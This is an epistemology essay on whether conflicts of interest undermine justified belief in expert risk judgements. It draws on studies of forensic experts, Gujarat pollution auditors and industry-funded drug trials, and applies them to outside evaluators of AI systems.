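# Whether conflict of interest undermines justified expert judgement in high-stakes risk assessment

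## What is a conflict of interest, and what would it be for one to undermine a judgement?

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money, a career or loyalty, could improperly influence a judgement that other people rely on. According to the philosopher Michael Davis's encyclopedia entry *Conflict of Interest*, the phrase took on roughly that meaning only in the middle of the twentieth century, as people came to depend more on experts and strangers. Much of the writing on the subject is in law and professional ethics, and deals with what conflicted experts ought to do. In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, the question is instead whether anyone has good grounds to believe an expert who stands to gain from the answer. This question matters most in risk assessment, where people can die if an expert wrongly says that something is safe.

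Suppose a company wants to release its new AI system and pays an outside evaluator to find out whether the system could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. She reports that it falls below the danger threshold. Her fee is the same whatever she concludes, but the company decides who gets the next contract. A reader of her report, perhaps a legislator or a journalist, has no access to the system and cannot check the tests, so he has to decide whether to believe her. The company is the interested party, meaning the person or organisation that gains or loses depending on the verdict.

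### Conflict, bias and misconduct

The most widely used definition comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who set out its terms in 1993. His restatement in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that people reasonably believe to create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement of a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the work, such as the welfare of patients or the quality of research. Secondary interests include income, promotion, recognition and favours to friends, and most are legitimate within limits. For the evaluator, the primary interest is assessing the system correctly, and the next contract is a secondary one.

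On this definition she has a conflict even if she never thinks about the next contract. Her circumstances are considered risky because of experience with other people in similar circumstances, not because of anything anyone knows about her. An expert who protests that money would never sway them may be right and still have a conflict, which is why Thompson thinks the protest misses the point.

According to what Davis calls the standard view, a person has a conflict of interest if and only if someone else relies on them to exercise judgement on that other person's behalf, and they have a special interest that tends to interfere with exercising it properly. Davis uses "judgement" narrowly, for decisions that no rulebook settles and on which competent people can disagree without any of them being obviously wrong. Reading a gauge doesn't count, and neither does the part of the evaluator's work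 where she puts a fixed set of questions to the system and counts the correct answers. But somebody also had to choose the questions, decide how hard to push the system for dangerous answers, and decide whether a nearly correct recipe counts as a failure. An interest can interfere with these decisions.

Davis defines interests broadly, to include love, gratitude and a person's own earlier statements. A biologist who tests a drug has a conflict if the inventor is her friend or her enemy. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who has built a reputation on warnings about AI has an interest that could bias their judgement against the company. Rules tend to focus on money because, according to Thompson, it is easier to measure and regulate. He does not claim that money corrupts more than other interests.

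Philosophers still dispute the definition, and Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, finds that a clear one "remains elusive". Carson (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions*, defines a conflict by the difficulty a person has in discharging the duties of an office, which would cover duties that need no judgement. That matters little for risk assessment, which relies heavily on judgement. A difference between Davis and Thompson matters more. On Davis's account, a conflicted expert is less reliable than she would otherwise be, more or less by definition, so the definition settles part of the epistemological question in advance. Thompson's account is the better place to start because it leaves open whether a conflict makes a particular expert less reliable.

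Bias is an actual tendency to err in one direction. A conflict of interest may or may not produce bias, and the direction of any bias can be hard to predict. In his commentary on a case called *Taking a Position of Influence*, Davis considers an engineer who is asked to help judge grant proposals that compete with her own. She might mark the rivals down, or she might try so hard to be fair that she marks them up. "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve," Davis tells her. We need measurements to find out how far interests shift experts' judgements, and in which direction.

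Conflict of interest also differs from misconduct. Thompson says that once a gift or the prospect of stock options has actually distorted a professional's judgement, there is no longer simply a conflict of interest but a different kind of offence, which may be negligence, scientific misconduct or bribery. That needs qualifying, because people can be biased in good faith. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which affiliation with an interested party influenced people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even where they had clear incentives to be objective, so they seem to have believed what they said. An evaluator who slants a verdict without noticing is biased, but whether she is also guilty of anything depends on how much care she took.

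### Independence from the developer, and independence of errors

An assessor is independent when she is free of the interested party's control and doesn't depend on it. She can be free in one respect and not in another:

- **Money:** whether the developer pays for this work, or for other work she would miss.
- **Organisation:** whether the developer can hire, dismiss or direct the people who do the testing.
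- **Access:** who decides which version of the system she sees, for how long, and with which records.
- **Publication:** whether the developer can edit, delay or block her report.

The evaluator in the example depends on the company for money. She almost certainly depends on it for access too, since outsiders ordinarily cannot test an unreleased system without the company's permission. Her contract might still allow her to publish whatever she finds. If a charity paid her fee instead, she would no longer depend on the company for money, but her access would be unaffected.

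Two sources are statistically independent when their errors are unconnected. Suppose two evaluators each miss one dangerous system in ten. If they are independent, both will miss the same dangerous system one time in a hundred (1/10 × 1/10). But if both use the same public set of test questions, and all their misses come from a gap in that set, they will miss the same system one time in ten, and the second report will add nothing to the first. This can happen even if neither evaluator has taken money from the developer. Sharing a funder is only one of many ways errors can become connected.

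### Justification and defeat

If a conflict of interest undermines a judgement, it damages somebody's justification for believing that judgement. A justified belief is one that a person holds on adequate grounds or has formed by a reliable process, but it need not be true. A reader with excellent reasons to trust the evaluator might reasonably believe the judgement and, through bad luck, still be wrong about the system.

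The two halves of that definition come from rival theories. Evidentialism, as Feldman and Conee define it in *Evidentialism* (1985), is the view that the quality of the believer's evidence determines whether a belief is justified. Someone who hears thunder and sees dark clouds has evidence that fits the belief that a storm is coming. The reader's evidence consists of the report, whatever he knows of the evaluator's earlier work, and the line at the foot of the page naming who paid for it. An evidentialist asks whether belief, disbelief or suspended judgement fits all of that evidence taken together.

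Reliabilists look instead at how the belief was formed. The theory goes back to Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). In its simplest form, it holds that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes as one that yields a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones. A woman who recognises her brother across a well-lit room has a justified belief even if she couldn't list the features she recognised him by. The reader's process is something like taking evaluators at their word, so the reader's belief is justified if doing so leads to the truth often enough.

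A reliabilist has to decide which cases count when judging whether evaluators are reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, across all or many uses of a method, from local reliability, in situations close to the one at hand. Evaluators' reports might be right nineteen times in twenty overall, but much less often when the developer is paying and the verdict suits it.

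A belief can also lose its justification. Epistemologists call information that removes or weakens justification a defeater, and they distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. *Defeat*, Simion's survey of the subject, retells a case in which Clarence hears from a colleague that her department will be hiring, then hears from the department head that the search has been cancelled. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. In another of Simion's cases, an expert tells a scientist that the experiment behind his belief was seriously flawed. The scientist learns that the experiment gave him no good reason to believe his hypothesis, which may still be true.

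If a conflict of interest is a defeater at all, it seems to be an undercutting one. Learning that the company paid for the tests may give the reader a reason to doubt that the evaluator would have reported otherwise had the AI system been dangerous, but it gives him no information about the system itself.

The epistemologist John Pollock's classic account defines a defeater as a fact which, added to a reason for belief, leaves no reason for belief. Simion objects that this makes no room for partial defeat, which weakens support without removing it. On her account, defeaters are facts that a person is in a position to know and that lower the probability of the belief on their evidence. So ignorance is not always an excuse. A doctor who has stopped reading the journals and still believes that stress causes stomach ulcers has a defeated belief, even though he never saw the contrary evidence.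 A reader who skips the funding statement may be in the same position. A groundless dislike of AI companies might stop the reader from believing the report, but prejudice is not a defeater, so it would not take away his justification for believing it.

### The expert, the reader and the institution

People who argue over whether a conflict of interest "undermines" an expert's judgement are often answering different questions. One may be asking whether the expert is justified in her verdict, another whether someone who relies on her is justified in believing it, and a third whether an institution ought to use her at all.

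An expert and a reader can easily differ in how justified they are in believing the same judgement, because they have different evidence. The evaluator watched the tests run and has the logs. If she did the work well, her belief that the system is below the threshold may be fully justified, while a reader who has seen only a summary and knows who paid for the work has much less evidence for it. Conversely, if an evaluator with a long and excellent record cuts corners once, a reader who knows the record but not the lapse has better grounds for trusting her report than she has for making it.

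Müller (2022), in *Epistemic Dependence, Cognitive Irrationality, and Epistemic Conflicts of Interests*, describes how one person's conflict of interest can lead another person to form false beliefs. His example is Jasmine, a teacher who belongs to a political party that has turned sceptical about climate change. She wants to keep her standing in the party and has come to share its view, so she teaches its arguments instead of the curriculum. Her student Farah, who does not have this interest, comes to hold the same false beliefs and passes the arguments on to friends and family.

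The institution's question is a practical one about which policy to adopt for many cases. Each option has drawbacks, and the answer may depend very little on whether the judgement in any one case is true. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025), for example, generally counts more than $5,000 in pay from an outside company over twelve months as a significant financial interest. If officials find that the interest could directly and significantly affect the design, conduct or reporting of research, the researcher must eliminate the conflict or agree on a plan to manage it. Nobody has to show that her results are wrong, and the policy is explicit that a conflict does not imply wrongdoing.

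Institutions sometimes have good reason to keep a conflicted expert. In Thompson's example, a scientist discovered a treatment and holds the patent on it, and letting her help design the clinical trial may be the only way to get valid results. Davis notes in *Commentary on "Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board"* that some conflicts are so trivial, and so burdensome to avoid, that a client is better off accepting them. An institution might also exclude an expert whose judgement everyone had good reason to believe.

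### The condition, evidence and safeguard views

On the condition view, belief in an expert's risk judgement is justified only if the expert is independent of the interested party. The reader should therefore not accept the evaluator's verdict on her word, however careful she was and however good her record. He should suspend judgement about whether the system is dangerous, much as if she had never written the report, until he has grounds that do not depend on her. Anyone who holds this view also has to say which kinds of independence it requires, since an evaluator may be free to publish and still depend on the developer for her income.

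On the evidence view, a conflict of interest is evidence about how reliable the expert is, and its weight varies with the case. Barrios, Lancieri, Levy and colleagues (2025) treat research papers similarly in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*. They define a paper's trustworthiness as the degree to which it moves people's prior beliefs towards its conclusions, and count an author's conflict of interest among the most significant influences on trustworthiness. Thompson also insists that conflicts are "not binary". They are more severe when the sum at stake is large, the relationship long and close, and the expert's discretion wide, and less severe when independent reviewers can check the work. So the reader should give the report some weight, with the amount depending on these factors. He may be justified in believing the evaluator if the contract is a small part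 of her income and outsiders have checked her methods, but he may not be if she lives on the company's fees and nobody else has seen the tests.

The safeguard view treats independence as a rule that institutions adopt to prevent error and keep trust, not as a requirement for justified belief in each case. Thompson's account of the purpose of conflict-of-interest policies fits this view well. On that account, the policies protect the integrity of professional judgement and sustain public confidence in it without inquiring into motives, which would be intrusive and would usually fail. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on Thompson's work, gives the same reasoning and adds that people who rely on professionals "must have good reason to trust their decisions". On the safeguard view, the evaluator's contract with the company does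 not by itself make the reader unjustified in believing her, provided his grounds are otherwise adequate. A regulator could still be right to require, in every case, an evaluator whom the company does not pay.

The condition view is incompatible with the other two, but a person can hold both the evidence view and the safeguard view. For example, the reader might discount the report somewhat because of who paid for it, still believe it, and want the law to forbid the arrangement.

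## How far do interests shift the judgements of experts?

Anyone who holds the evidence view needs to know how much to discount a conflicted expert, which depends on how far interests move experts' judgements. Researchers have measured this in two ways. In experiments, they choose which experts are given an interest. In observational studies, they compare experts who already have an interest with experts who don't, for instance by comparing drug trials funded by manufacturers with trials funded by others. There are far more observational studies, but they are harder to interpret, since a company may fund trials of a drug because the drug already looks good.

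### Forensic experts who scored the same files

When an American court decides how dangerous an offender is, the prosecution and the defence can each hire a psychologist or psychiatrist to assess him. If the prosecution's experts give higher risk scores than the defence's, working for the prosecution may have changed their judgement, or lawyers may have picked experts who already tended to score the way they wanted.

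*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that separates these explanations. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers offered 118 experienced experts a two-day workshop on tests for sexually violent offenders in return for some paid consulting. They then paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists, none of them chosen by a lawyer, to review the same case files, and led some to believe they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence.

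Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than experts who thought they were working for the defence. The effect sizes ranged up to d = 0.85, where d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 times in 100, compared with 50 if the side had no effect.

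The experts used the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits with a maximum score of 40, and the Static-99R, which is more structured. The PCL-R leaves a lot to the assessor's clinical inference. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* points out that allegiance had a stronger effect on the PCL-R than on the Static-99R. That fits Davis's account, in which interests interfere with judgement rather than with reading a gauge.

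Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that, on the three main cases, prosecution experts gave PCL-R scores averaging about three points higher than those of defence experts. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in nearly a third of the pairings. Allegiance does not account for all of these large gaps, since experts would disagree even without it. On a rough calculation, normally distributed scores with the same spread but no allegiance effect would put the prosecution's score more than six points higher in a little under a fifth of pairings.

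The experiment compares the two sides' experts with each other, so it doesn't show how far either side's scores differ from those an unhired expert would give. Murrie and colleagues also claim an effect only among "some" experts, and there could be an average gap even if many didn't shift their scores at all. Still, the interest was weak, because these experts had a single consulting job and no long relationship with a client. On the other hand, they didn't face cross-examination, which might make an expert more careful.

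### Bias without awareness

Murrie's experts may not have known that they were leaning towards their side. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, written after a series of American financial scandals, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) propose "moral seduction theory" to explain why professionals with conflicts are often unaware of how compromised they have become. They also propose a second theory, about the politics of the issue, to explain why such conflicts are so common in the big accounting firms. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how far conflicts shift judgements.

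In what psychologists call motivated reasoning, a person's wish for one conclusion affects how they weigh the evidence, even though they believe they are weighing it impartially. The 2010 experiments by Moore and colleagues provide evidence of this, since participants' private judgements shifted along with their public statements.

If this is right, an expert's sincerity is a poor guide to whether her interest has affected her judgement. Incentives for accuracy would also have limited effect, because a bonus gives her little reason to change a judgement she already thinks is accurate.

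### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The experiment closest to the AI evaluator example took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory chooses and pays its audit firm, which is supposed to visit in each of three seasons, take samples of waste water and chimney gas, and report the readings.

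The Gujarat High Court built safeguards into the audit system it set up. Audit teams must renew their certification every two years and may audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm may audit the same plant at most three years in a row. The Board can decertify an auditor whose reports turn out to be inaccurate.

These rules did little good. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). At such prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the audits were useless for enforcement and gave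 most of them only a formal review.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- **Assignment:** the researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment:** a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings.
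- **Checking:** staff from engineering colleges came back unannounced and measured a random 20% of the readings again, at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses:** in the second year only, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants had received no warning, and the checks did not affect their pay. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare what auditors reported under each system with what the colleges measured at the same plants.

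Under the old system, the auditors' reports differed greatly from the colleges' readings. For suspended particles in chimney gas, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. The auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, which is low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Even if the 7% of plants that auditors reported as over the limit really were, the auditors reported at most about one violation in eight (7/59).

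Some of the false readings made plants look dirtier than they were. The colleges found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was less work for an auditor than taking and documenting a very low reading. So part of what looks like loyalty to the client may have been auditors saving themselves work.

Across all pollutants, the colleges found 55.7% of readings within the limit under the old system, while the auditors reported a share 28.8 percentage points higher (standard error 2.3). The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. The new system reduced this false compliance by 23.4 points (standard error 3.9), or 81%. If auditors seldom failed a plant that complied, then under the old system they passed about two-thirds of the readings that were over a limit (28.8/44.3),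 compared with about one in seven under the new system (5.4/38.5).

Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' readings for suspended particles still fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms (nine of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second) worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points (standard error 2.2) less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than under the old, which suggests that the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues also measured each firm's reports against the colleges' readings, but the within-firm improvement on this measure was 0.153 standard deviations (standard error 0.099), which chance might explain. However, real differences in pollution are unlikely to account for the higher readings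 under the new system, because the plants under it were, if anything, cleaner than the others.

The plants responded to the more truthful audits by polluting less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. A handful of very dirty plants in the old system influence that estimate, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

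### Independence or checking?

The Gujarat experiment tested all four changes together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without the checks, a plant could pay the assigned auditor on the side for a good report. Auditors known to be lenient would still win business if they weren't randomly assigned. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling has little reason to sample.

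Two findings suggest that checking and rewards had effects of their own. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.257 standard deviations (standard error 0.092) relative to the old. The researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, so something else that changed then could explain the rise. There was also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system when the colleges had recently checked them there, even though these auditors still depended on the plants that had hired them.

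Independence may therefore explain only part of the gain. The experiment gives good reason to distrust an auditor whom the plant chose and nobody checks, but it provides much less evidence about a plant-chosen auditor whose readings are regularly checked.

The auditors' response to the bonus also bears on whether they knew they were misreporting. Duflo and colleagues mention earlier work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. In Gujarat, however, auditors became much more accurate when the system changed, and someone who writes down a reading that nobody took presumably knows it is made up. Motivated reasoning is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the misreporting there, though the experiment doesn't refute the psychological claim, since the new system also loosened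 the tie between auditor and client. Conflicts of interest can evidently produce both unnoticed bias and deliberate misreporting, and bonuses seem a better remedy for the second.

### The fear of losing the client

In Gujarat, an auditor who reported the truth risked losing a client to a more lenient firm. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, have the same problem because the company that issues the debt often pays for the rating.

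Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Differences in the agencies' methods would not easily explain this pattern, though they might explain some disagreement.

They also cite a study from the same year, in which Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at one agency judged collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors in slices. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side. The gap between the teams' judgements also predicted later downgrades. Because both teams had the same employer, a reader who knew only that the agency had a conflict of interest couldn't have told which team's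 judgements to trust more.

### Who pays for drug trials

The largest body of observational evidence concerns medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021) describes the usual method. Researchers collect the trials for an area of treatment or a class of drugs, sort them by declared funding, and count how often the results favour the sponsor.

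*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) is a review published by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. It combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with studies funded in other ways, covering more than 8,000 trials in total. It found a risk ratio of 1.27 for favourable results, which means that if 50 in 100 studies with other funding favour a product, about 63 or 64 in 100 industry-sponsored studies do.

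| Industry-sponsored compared with other studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 | Not stated |
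| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | Not stated |

The row on harms matters most for risk assessment, and it has the weakest evidence. The interval runs from sponsored studies being a third less likely to report favourable safety findings to their being nearly three times as likely. Decades of research have established fairly well that industry funding is associated with more favourable findings about whether a drug works. Lundh and colleagues could conclude almost nothing about whether the same is true for safety.

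Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, said in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) that the review provided "definitive evidence" of bias from pharmaceutical funding. That claim is stronger than the review's grades for its evidence, which are moderate at best. The association between industry funding and results that favour sponsors is well established, but whether the funding causes those results is a separate question.

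More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsorship. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.4), but the ratio of the two percentages is only about 1.15. Odds ratios exaggerate differences when the outcome is common, so this one is not directly comparable with the risk ratios in the Cochrane review.

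These percentages also show that sponsored trials seldom produce results unfavourable to the sponsor. If 92% of such trials favour the company, another favourable result is hardly surprising, whatever the truth about the drug.

### Why sponsored trials pass the quality checks

Lundh and colleagues found little evidence that sponsored trials were run worse than others. Medical reviewers' standard checks include whether the trial allocated patients to treatments in a random order, whether staff could foresee the next allocation, and whether too many patients dropped out. Sponsored trials did no worse on these checks and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who gets which treatment.

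The checks test only whether researchers answered their question properly, so a trial can pass even if the question was the wrong one. A company that wants a good result can compare its drug with a placebo instead of the best rival, or with a rival at too low a dose. The trial can then be impeccable and still give a doctor little help in deciding which drug to prescribe.

There is evidence that industry and independent sponsors design trials differently. *Efficacy of Levetiracetam in Patients With Pediatric Epilepsy*, a 2026 review of 25 trials of an epilepsy drug in children, found a strong association between who funded a trial and what it compared the drug with (p = 0.006). Industry supported 11 of the trials and independent sources supported 12, while the funding of the other two was unknown.

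Selective publication can mislead readers even when every trial addresses a good question. Suppose two drugs are equally good and the maker of one runs eight trials comparing them. By chance, its drug comes out ahead in four. The company publishes those four and one of the others. Readers will find that the drug came out ahead in four of the five published trials, and all five will pass the checks. This can happen without anyone misjudging anything in the trials. A sponsor could get much the same result by choosing which honest researchers to fund, as models in a later section show.

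Lundh and colleagues found no difference in selective outcome reporting, but this covers only whether published trials left out some of the outcomes they had measured. It doesn't detect trials that were never published.

Sponsors can also influence the write-up. In the Cochrane review, conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies. This is the easiest distortion for a reader to catch, since it only requires comparing a study's conclusions with its results.

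Outsiders can usually only infer these choices from patterns across many studies. The tobacco industry is an exception because millions of pages of its internal documents became public. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* examines an industry-backed study of second-hand smoke and uses such documents to trace how the industry developed and presented scientific results to support its lobbying. It warns readers to look for subtle influence on how results are presented when the industry funding the research wants to affect regulation. Motivated reasoning can't explain the industry's own planning, although some of the scientists it paid may have believed everything they wrote.

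### Do sponsors just back the winners?

The association between funding and results could have an innocent explanation. Companies know a lot about their products before they pay for large trials, and they have little reason to spend millions testing ones they expect to fail. If they mostly fund trials of products that are likely to work, sponsored trials will produce favourable results more often even if every result is accurate. Readers would then have no reason to discount a trial because a company sponsored it.

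The Cochrane comparison can't rule out the possibility that the sponsored trials tested better drugs, because its papers typically compare trials across a field or a class of drugs. To rule that out, a study has to compare experts' judgements of the same thing.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) uses the fact that different parties often test the same two psychiatric drugs against each other. Which drug works better shouldn't depend on who pays for the trial, so if the results vary with the sponsor, sponsors' choosing to fund better drugs can't explain the difference.

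One of Oostrom's cases is the antidepressant Effexor, which its maker, Wyeth, compared with Prozac. According to ScienceBlog, Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of three with other funding. This is weak evidence by itself, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight if funding made no difference. But Oostrom began with 509 published trials, and across her data a drug looked substantially better when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. In a draft of the paper, she put the difference at 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35, which made a sponsored drug appear 49% more effective.

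The trials could still differ in their patients or in how they were run. Oostrom found that the features she could observe did not explain the gap, but that publication bias was important. This supports selective publication as the explanation, rather than researchers misreading their own data. The 49% is therefore mainly a reason to distrust the published record as a whole, rather than evidence that a particular sponsored trial overstated its result by half.

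Comparing studies sponsored by rival companies is another way to test whether interests shift judgements. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviews studies of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, are worth their price. Every company-sponsored study concluded that the company's own statin was good value compared with the alternatives studied, including competing statins. If two companies each find their own drug to be better value than the other's, either at least one of them is wrong or their studies addressed different questions.

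The experiments avoid the difficulty. Murrie's experts read identical files, and the researchers in Gujarat randomly chose which plants would get the new system, so we can be confident that in both cases the arrangement changed what experts reported. Oostrom's evidence for such an effect is nearly as strong. The comparisons pooled by Lundh and colleagues provide much weaker evidence, although they cover far more trials than anyone else's.

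### How much the effect varies

No single discount for conflicts of interest would suit all cases. The association between funding and conclusions looks stronger in nutrition research than in medicine. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable conclusion were four to eight times higher in studies funded by the drink's manufacturer than in studies with no industry funding. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with seven of the other 19.

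In *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, Lesser and colleagues cite an earlier odds ratio for drug research of 3.6 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 4.91), from a meta-analysis of 37 studies. Even so, the nutrition figures may reflect less distortion than they appear to. The nutrition studies looked at different drinks and different health effects, which gives companies more opportunity to fund the studies they expect to have favourable results. No one has held the product and the question fixed in nutrition research, as Oostrom did for psychiatric drugs.

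The effects measured in studies that isolate the influence of an interest also vary widely in size. Telling forensic experts which side had hired them moved PCL-R scores by about three points out of 40, and moved scores on a more structured instrument by less. In Gujarat, where plants could shop around for cheap reports that the regulator hardly read, auditors passed most of the readings that were over the legal limit. A reader who knew only that an expert had a conflict of interest could not tell how unreliable her judgement was. It would help much more to know how much discretion she had, whether the client could easily replace her, and whether anyone would check her work.

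### No measurement yet for AI evaluation

None of these studies involved evaluators of AI systems, and there appears to be no published experiment measuring how far a developer's money or choice of evaluator shifts an evaluation's verdict. There is good reason to suspect an effect. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the leading developers largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what becomes public. That resembles the old system in Gujarat, although evidence of such control doesn't measure bias.

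It is also hard to apply an estimate from another field to AI evaluation. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms competing on price for work that nobody valued. An AI evaluator with few competitors and a public reputation may have more to lose from a false report. But any competent engineer with permission to enter a plant can remeasure its chimney emissions, whereas there may be no agreed way to measure whether an AI system would substantially help someone build a weapon. Evaluators would then have to rely more on judgement, which is where Murrie and colleagues found the larger effect.

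Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving a group of evaluators the same test records from one AI system, telling half that the developer had hired them and half that a regulator had, and comparing how dangerous each half judged the system to be. A version of the Gujarat experiment would be harder, because a second team would have to repeat a random share of the tests unannounced, and developers would have to give that team access.

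## Can an expert with a stake be justified, and can someone who relies on that expert?

The experiments on forensic experts and pollution auditors measured how much interests shift verdicts across whole groups. An expert who reads about them, and anyone who relies on her, still has to work out what the results mean for her verdict.

### An engineer with a bonus at stake

Suppose one of the company's engineers tests the AI system before the outside evaluator arrives. She runs several hundred trials, reads the transcripts and concludes that the system falls below the danger threshold. Her work is careful and the results support her conclusion. She will get a large bonus if the company releases the system this quarter. Then she reads about the forensic experts and wonders whether the bonus has swayed her too.

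Philosophers would call what she has learned higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well she has assessed her other evidence. A standard example is a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport, then notices that she is flying so high that the thin air could impair her reasoning without her feeling it. Her altitude doesn't change how much fuel is in the tank, but she would be reckless to keep trusting her calculation.

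The bonus may also be an irrelevant influence, meaning something that affects a belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that he accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language that people who had studied at Oxford tended to accept, and that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. Roger White discusses this kind of case in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010) and doubts that such discoveries have any special power to undermine a belief. Every belief has causes, many of which have nothing to do with its truth. On White's view, learning about them matters when it gives the believer evidence that she is likely to be wrong. Cohen's case may trouble people simply because equally able philosophers disagree with him.

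Katia Vavova, in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), defends the principle that someone should lower her confidence to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the reasoning in doubt, so the engineer can't show that her judgement is sound by rereading the transcripts and finding them as convincing as before. But Vavova doesn't require her to prove her own reliability from scratch. Nobody could do that, so requiring it would leave nobody justified in believing anything.

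This argument implies that the engineer should be less confident that the system is safe. Her bonus gives her a motive to find it safe, and such motives make people in similar positions more likely to reach the convenient verdict, whether or not it is true. She has no independent reason to think she is an exception, so she has a good independent reason to think she might be mistaken.

The claim about people in similar positions is the weakest step, because the size of the effect depends heavily on how much judgement the task requires. If the engineer only had to count correct answers and compare the total with a pass mark fixed in advance, the bonus could have had little effect on the result.

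Even a real bias need not overturn her verdict. Suppose she scores the system's danger at 20 out of 100, the threshold is 50, and engineers with bonuses tend to score about ten points too low. Correcting for that gives 30, still well below the threshold. If she had scored it at 45, the same correction would give 55, which is above it. Higher-order evidence of this kind therefore damages close verdicts much more than clear ones.

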